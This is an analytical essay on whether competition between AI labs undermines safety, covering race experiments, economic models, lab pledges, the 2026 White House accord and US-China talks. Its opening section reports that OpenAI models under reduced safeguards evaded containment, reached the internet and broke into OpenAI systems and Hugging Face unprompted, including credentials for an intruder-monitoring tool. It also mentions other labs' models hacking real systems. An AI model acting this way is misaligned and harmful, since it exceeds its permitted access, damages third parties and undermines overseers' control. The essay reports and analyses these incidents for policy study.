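The most serious test of these practices came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack and had reduced their usual safeguards for the purpose. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack another company. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this.

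Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They could also read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI, including some for a tool its security staff used to watch for intruders.

Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks. In its running account of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had shut down and encrypted the research model, which it had never intended to release. It also invited independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved and publish their findings. Few companies would have taken these steps in 2021. But the pause came after the attack, and OpenAI chose its length and scope.

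The incident happened partly because the problem is hard. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, so OpenAI could not have repaired it in advance. No lab yet knows how to train a capable model to stay reliably within its task. Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Similar accidents at three companies do not rule out haste, because all three may have been rushing.

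Engineers understand how to confine a model better than how to train it not to try to escape. A lab can test a dangerous model on computers with no physical connection to anything else. This is slow and inconvenient, and it rules out some realistic tests, so a company in a hurry has more reason to rely on software barriers. The agents also identified a weakness in OpenAI's test system that had recently become public, which suggests that ordinary maintenance may have fallen behind.

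The warning signs are the strongest evidence of haste. OpenAI saw them weeks before the attack and could have stopped the tests while it investigated, without any scientific breakthrough. But the signs may have looked much less clear at the time than they did in August. They also cannot show whether fear of a rival kept the tests running or OpenAI's staff misjudged how far the models would go.

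## Is competition the cause of the safety shortfalls?

Many specialists blame competition for weak safety, but the two can occur together without one causing the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts, one participant raised their scores after deciding that cutting corners and pressure to deploy could lead to quite severe harms. If competition is to blame, the same companies would have taken more care without rivals, but several other explanations imply that they would not have.

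### What else could explain weak safety?

Some developers may simply think the risk is small. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. A company that sees little danger has little reason to test for it, whether or not it has rivals. This explanation works less well for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives have publicly warned about AI. They might still expect the worst dangers to come later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the industry's approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

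Safety is also hard, and removing every competitor would not solve the technical problems. But that difficulty explains only why a safeguard isn't ready, not why a company goes ahead without it. Competition could affect that decision, because a company with no rivals could wait without falling behind.

Bad management can produce the same haste without a race. The V-22 Osprey programme skipped dangerous tests to meet a funding deadline. OpenAI kept testing its models for weeks after the first warning signs of the Hugging Face attack, but a badly organised team at a monopoly could have done the same. Shortage of money is a related cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that many AI companies are start-ups with enormous losses, whose managers worry about survival as well as market share.

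Political deregulation is easier to test as a cause because its start can be dated. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which the White House issued on 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. OpenAI had already squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week in May 2024, and Anthropic had widened its exception for when rivals are careless that October, so deregulation under Trump cannot have caused either. It may have encouraged what companies did later. It is also partly a product of the race, since American politicians have defended light regulation as a way to stay ahead of China.

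### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move and then saw what the other had done. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

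A player who made unsafe moves could also lose everything they had earned. The chance of this setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if every round was unsafe. Only players who won or tied faced this risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction, and the 60 and 90 per cent groups made unsafe moves almost equally often.

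The game's rules may partly explain this. Over nine rounds, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe move carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so players in both groups had a reason to make one occasionally.

The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after players had not behaved as the first model predicted. This group played unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test results and regressions both show more unsafe play in this group. The difference was not statistically significant in the main regressions, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round on.

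Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The strongest was that people tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. A rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the regression, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 to 70 per cent. But in another regression, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance.

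The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to play unsafely, but mainly when both players had played safely in the previous round. That result was statistically significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In the simplest version that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely.

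The experiment also can't show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a move in one round may not have caused the move in the next. A game like this can show whether a particular incentive is enough to change what people do under known rules, but not that a company faces the same incentive, or that a board with months to decide would respond like a stranger playing for small sums. Any harm in the game falls only on the unsafe winner, who loses money, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people who took no part in the race.

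### What happens when there are more companies?

Economists have instead assumed that companies compete and worked out the effect on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the company down. The model assumes that coming first is very valuable and that a disaster hurts every company, whoever causes it. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, they put a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

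Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to build AGI even though it is a bad bet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of earning its builder $100 billion and a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every company $200 billion. A company that builds it loses $20 billion on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company that stays out faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize and loses $80 billion on average, so it joins in. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, suggested that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

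The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches nearly the opposite result. Its model assumes that disaster strikes if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. Danger then arises only with at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Neither paper tests its model on real AI companies, so choosing between their results depends on which assumptions seem more realistic.

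### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of competition. The model follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and safety research always gets 5 per cent. Gan assumed that labs use 50 per cent for capability research when they race. The model also has racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

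The labs have three reasons to hurry. First, they prefer to have their profits sooner. Second, a catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss. Third, a lab that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Gan removed the second and third reasons separately and then together.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
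|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| The prize still rewards speed, but each lab counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule sets the same share for every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap in risk between racing and a common rule is 69 percentage points. Taking away the reward for speed removes 63 of them, or 91 per cent of the gap. But it accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap if the labs already count all the danger they add. The average of these two shares is 65 per cent, which fell to 44 per cent when Gan assumed that racing carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75.

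We can't infer from these figures why real labs hurry. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level made the labs choose 50 per cent, after accounting for the other two motives. Any haste with another cause, such as managers underestimating the danger, would therefore be counted as competition. In the model, if the risk from racing were below about 12 per cent, the labs would use at least half of their computing power for capability research even with no reward for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent, though these did not concern a rapid takeoff. So labs may hurry because developers think the risk is small rather than because they are racing, and we can't use the model to tell which explanation is right.

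The model also holds safety spending fixed. It explains why labs might go too fast, but does little to explain why a lab would cut a test or withhold a report.

In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This is surprising because Bostrom had expected shared research to make a race closer and more dangerous. Their conclusions differ because Bostrom assumes that rivals can still beat one another after sharing their methods, while Gan assumes that they all arrive together. Bostrom's assumption looks more realistic, since real companies publish late and keep some findings back.

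### Do companies that are behind cut more corners?

If competition drives companies to neglect safety, a company's position in the race should affect how careful it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is more careful when its lead is longer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a similar pattern for two companies whose risk grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is high enough, the leader pauses at some point, while a company that is behind always develops at full speed until it catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a competitor that is far behind may give up instead of taking risks.

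In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the best safety grades as well as some of the most capable models. Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale where 4 is an A, against 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These grades seem to fit the idea that pressure to catch up leads labs to neglect safety, but they could also differ without that pressure. The leaders have more staff to run tests and write reports, and companies that disclose more get better grades.

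Leaders' beliefs about AI risk do not reliably predict their companies' grades either. Mistral, whose leaders dismiss the risks, came last. But the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, even though its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for years. National rules affect some grades. The institute's reviewers attributed much of the rating of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to Chinese regulation, yet last-placed Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

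Following one company as its position changes is more informative, because its culture probably changes more slowly than its position. Google overrode its usual caution when ChatGPT put it behind, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview while it was ahead. Both cases fit the theory. But OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o while most people still considered OpenAI the leader, and Meta's safety grade improved in 2026 although Meta was not leading. These four cases are too few to settle the question, and they were chosen because they are well known.

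Rivals in the same market behave very differently, so culture and leadership seem to explain more of the difference between companies than competition does. Competition better explains the changes they share, such as the retreat from promises to pause. But a company that wants to escape a burdensome promise has an obvious reason to blame its rivals, so even this evidence needs to be treated with care.

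### Does talk of a race create one?

Race rhetoric is public talk that presents AI development as a contest one side must win. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages cooperation. They treated an actual race, and somebody winning it, as separate dangers. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national race to superintelligence, and that American policy based on belief in such a race could help cause one.

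He and several co-authors have also studied who spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that research, describes technology companies promoting a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation.

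The usual reply is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. In a passage quoted in *Against Racing to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China was still a contender. The paper itself argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, promises most of the same benefits with much less risk.

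Whether talk can start a race depends on the companies' incentives. If a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, it will rush however kindly people describe that rival. Talk matters more if each company would prefer to be careful as long as the other is. In the earlier example, testing is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to test too, so a speech that lowered a company's estimate of that likelihood from 70 to 60 per cent could start a race that neither company wanted.

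Talk of a race seems to have mattered little between companies. Google declared its "code red" because ChatGPT was popular, and it would have lost customers even if nobody had called it a race. Governments know less about each other's projects, so they depend more on what people tell them. Talk of a race has had its clearest effect on regulation, as the House Speaker's warning about China suggests. If weak rules allow companies to compete at the expense of safety, such talk may have made the commercial race more dangerous without starting it.

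### Would ordinary regulation be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that competition can make companies unsafe but see this as a familiar problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they list American industries that went through a race to the bottom, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave workers or customers to bear the cost of accidents, and each race ended once regulation made the companies bear it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI arms races to differ from sector to sector, and want each sector's regulators to handle the race in that sector.

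Their history of steamboats and mining shows what can happen without outside rules. The 2019 argument lacked such examples and relied on drug companies to show that rules prevent a race to the bottom. The history also suggests that competition and weak regulation caused the harm together, since companies kept competing after their industries became safer. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, also blamed a lack of regulation for the AI companies' poor grades, Fortune (2025) reported.

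Narayanan and Kapoor give self-driving cars as a modern example. Waymo was cautious and did well. After serious accidents, Uber sold its self-driving unit and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise. This suggests that carelessness can hurt a company commercially when the accidents are visible and the company is clearly responsible.

Regulation by sector fits AI products better than it fits the labs that build general models. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool before hospitals use it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital, bank or airline had bought them, so no sector's regulator would have been responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor are less concerned about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy them, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. Many people who worry about racing expect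 the worst harm from development races and military AI.

### What evidence would settle it?

A better and fairly cheap experiment would give some participants a rival and have others develop the same technology alone, with the same rewards for speed. If the participants with rivals took more risks, competition would be the cause, at least in the game. A third group could face a disaster that hurts both players, which would be closer to the situation that worries people about AI.

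For real companies, the most useful evidence would be internal test schedules. Investigators would need to know how long a lab planned to test each model, which tests its staff considered necessary, what testing it did, and when it learned of a rival's plans. If labs regularly cut necessary tests after such news but kept to their schedules at other times, it would be hard to blame bad management or the difficulty of the work. The sample would have to include uneventful launches, because newspapers mostly report the rushed ones. A court or regulator could demand these records, and a regulator could publish the pattern without revealing any company's plans.

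A rule that made every major lab slow down would be a stronger test, because it would remove much of the pressure from rivals without changing the labs' managers or the technical problems. If competition was the main cause, labs would use the extra time to run tests they had skipped. If the labs think the risk is small, they would do only what the rule required. If the technical problems are too hard, labs would run more tests and still not know how to make their models safe.

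## Can rival developers slow down together?

The researchers of 2019 thought companies could escape a race to the bottom by cooperating. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that companies close to AGI would race one another and leave too little time for safety.

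Such a promise gives the leader less reason to hurry, because one of its followers has agreed not to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. The promise is also less effective with many competitors than with two. If OpenAI had joined forces with Anthropic in 2026, Google and the Chinese labs would still have been close behind. When the leading labs are only months apart, each can believe it will be first, and if they all do, none of them would stop.

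In a later post about planning for AGI, OpenAI cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides the company. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could involve every lab, but it is a forecast rather than a promise. OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause.

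### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement in May saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't commit them to any action.

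The next pledges were more specific. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Other companies joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 per cent, though a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe.

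Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. The forum let rivals talk but gave them no power over one another's plans. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities should pause and tell the others, who would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities, but the labs did not adopt the scheme.

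In May 2024, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul made the pledge that came closest to a joint promise to stop. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Most of the leading companies published a framework, though two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no full one in mid-2026. But by then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

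### Summer 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems, and warned that AI might eventually design its own successors. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would mostly change who was in front, but said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

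Anthropic also explained that verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have solved such problems for some weapons, but it took decades.

Four days later, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. It wrote that the incentives from commercial and national competition were "hard to escape". In the same post, OpenAI named building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals, which The Decoder found hard to reconcile with the call to slow down. At the time, both companies were releasing models roughly every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah.

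"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, was the most widely supported statement and came from employees. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

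The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By 13 September it had 1,386, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn and are weak evidence of what people who did not sign think.

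The statement was easy to agree with because it asked only for preparation. The Decoder reported that the signatories' comments show they disagreed about what should follow. The statement also reflected less opposition to management than the number of signatures might imply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

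### Amodei's plan and the replies

In early September Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that turned the idea into a plan. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, lists its three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices.
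2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments work with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, to make the effort global.

The steps get harder in that order. Anthropic could take the first alone and promised to do so. Amodei thought the second would need government help and some exemptions from antitrust law. He divided the third into stages, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing before release and then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that this could make AI much safer.

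Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. None of the three men proposed a speed or a date. Musk also had a commercial connection to Anthropic, which rents a lot of data-centre capacity from him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

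President Trump said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. Amodei repeated Trump's phrase "whoever wins AI wins" after a White House meeting on 29 September. He called the point very important, then added that the technology had very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

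### The White House accord

At that meeting Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

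None of this requires a company to slow down. Earlier that day Trump had said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use (*'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, NDTV Profit, 2026). The text does leave open turning the measures into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

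The accord has since gained deadlines, which officials and the six companies agreed on at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee will aim to have met. Outsiders can check whether companies keep these promises, which was often not possible with the 2023 commitments. But a company could meet every deadline without slowing its AI development.

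### Is it legal to slow down together?

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks like the kind of deal antitrust law exists to prevent. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that American courts do not accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In September 2026 it was still unclear whether the authorities would allow such an agreement.

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, and he was right about much of that work. A lab needs nobody's permission to admit evaluators or delay its own model, and companies can usually share safety research. The legal risk grows when rivals agree on how fast each may develop its models. American law gives companies wide freedom to lobby together for a rule that would be illegal for them to agree on privately. That may be one reason why the July statement was addressed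 to the government and did not propose a deal between the labs, although it also called for foreign companies to take part.

The labs also face legal risk if they don't slow down. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, Claims Journal reported. If such suits succeed, a court could slow every defendant at once, which the companies have struggled to do by agreement. But executives may become less willing to discuss risks in public if plaintiffs can use their words in a lawsuit.

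### A limit on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

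Any limit has to be defined by some measurement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and applies to any language model, so an inspector could use it to compare different companies' systems.

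Four days later Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a lab rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

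Anthropic's publication of the figures may matter more than the disagreement. Anthropic gave a competitor information about its own models to help design a limit that would bind both companies. This is much closer to what Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had in mind in 2019 than a statement of shared concern would be. However, by early December the labs had not agreed on a measure or a limit.

### Talks between the United States and China

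Amodei had warned that if American labs held back and China broke its word, China could become dominant. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

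The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not slow anyone's research even if both governments kept to it. The incident channel seems more useful for a future agreement, because it could give officials practice in exchanging information that embarrasses them.

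### Why a slow response makes cheating attractive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow AI development without government involvement. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Each chooses how fast to develop its AI, from not at all up to a maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

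If the danger is low enough, the companies race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between these levels, either outcome can last, because each company does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or going only as fast as safety allows. The companies' expectations of each other then matter as much as the danger.

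This assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. In practice, a company's best AI systems are often internal, and its rivals learn about them months later. In a version of the model with such a delay, a company can cheat by racing in secret until its rival finds out. If a company doing safety research advances at half of full speed, six months of secret racing gives the cheater a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too, but it can't go faster than the cheater, so it never closes the gap.

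The table shows how the delay changes the choice. The growth and discount rates come from one of the paper's examples, but the level of danger is an invented value from the middle range, held constant. Profits are scaled so that honest pacing earns 100.

| Delay before the rival can respond (in the model's units of time) | Expected profit from cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 91 |
| 0.1 | 95 |
| 0.27 | 100 |
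| 0.5 | 105 |
| The rival never finds out | 111 |

Cheating becomes worthwhile once the delay exceeds about 0.27. If the danger were lower, pacing would fail even with a short delay, and if it were high enough, pacing would work despite any delay. Laboratory research by Friedman and colleagues, described in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), similarly found that players cooperated more when they could retaliate faster.

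Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy, which gives Amodei's first step a purpose beyond catching unsafe practices. But evaluators shorten the delay only if rivals learn what they find. The accord's auditors will report to the board of the company they audit, so they may not reassure its competitors. METR helped more by publishing its November finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

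Countries have a similar problem, and Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it gets worse during a pause. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns mostly by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both stopped but kept buying chips, a follower that broke the agreement after two years would have enough extra computing power to catch up in under six months.

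The other country therefore has less and less time to respond, and both have to pay for closer monitoring. With Gan's figures, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause. Gan's numbers are assumptions about a hypothetical future, but they suggest that an agreement that does not limit chip purchases would need better and better inspection to last.

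### The five factors of 2019

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield named five things that make cooperation more attractive, and the events of 2026 affected them very unevenly.

Trust between the American labs rose a little. Altman matched Amodei's offer on evaluators the same day, and Anthropic shared its perplexity figures. But the labs also had reasons for suspicion, since Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause only months before it asked others to consider pausing. Trust between the United States and China was still so low that advocates of a slowdown planned for betrayal.

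If rival developers slowed down together, they would all have more time for safety research and face less risk of a public backlash. Nick Reese, a former homeland security official, suggested in an Associated Press story that the industry could measure success as airlines do, partly by how long it has gone without a crash. But labs that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing need fast growth to pay for it. Even a slowdown that all of them joined would hurt them if it slowed sales, so they have less to gain from one than they would have had in 2019.

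What a company loses by being careful alone seems to depend on how long it is careful for. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The pause used up a little over a tenth of a four-month lead. OpenAI has also made short pauses routine. Fortune (2026) reported that staff must stop a training run or test if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. A company would lose far more by pausing for a year, especially if rivals had self-improving AI by the time it resumed.

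Of these factors, the advantage of cheating while others hold back improved least. If AI can speed up its own development, even a few months of secret work could produce a lasting lead. The accord that the labs signed in 2026 did not reduce this advantage, because it sets no limits and has no penalties. A limit on self-improving AI would help only if inspectors could detect violations quickly.

The shared downside changed most. Several labs' models had broken into real systems, and Altman said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. The employees published their statement a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised the idea of slowing down before the disclosure. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI, the Associated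 Press reported. Companies that see little danger have less reason to join an agreement.

The pattern fits the 2019 paper fairly well. Rivals agreed on audits and evaluators, which require little sacrifice and are easy to see, but not on speed, where cheating is tempting and hard to detect. However, the five factors are flexible enough to explain many outcomes after the fact. They would have been a stronger guide if someone had used them in 2025 to predict which measures the labs would accept.

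### Were the labs trapped, cooperating or protecting themselves?

Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs describe it in much the same way. Before the June statements, Amodei and Hassabis had already said that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, according to Semafor. The labs' behaviour suggests that competition constrains them less than this. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity risks, and on 28 September it held back Astra 6.1 for failing its safety standards. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Neither company waited for a rival to agree. Labs can evidently tolerate delays of weeks or a few months, so competition seems a better explanation for their reluctance to pause for long than for a skipped test.

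Critics thought Anthropic was acting out of self-interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China and letting the government stop unsafe models. Both measures could hurt competitors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to the company's confidential filing for a share listing, reportedly made days before its June statement.

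The timing is weak evidence of a sales tactic. A warning about AI's power may impress investors, but a company about to sell shares would not normally suggest that its main product should improve more slowly. Self-interest explains the request for chip controls better than it explains the offer to admit evaluators, since Anthropic said it would admit them whatever its rivals did. The employees' motives also seem mixed, because their statement called for tools that could one day reduce the value of the shares many of them own in their companies.

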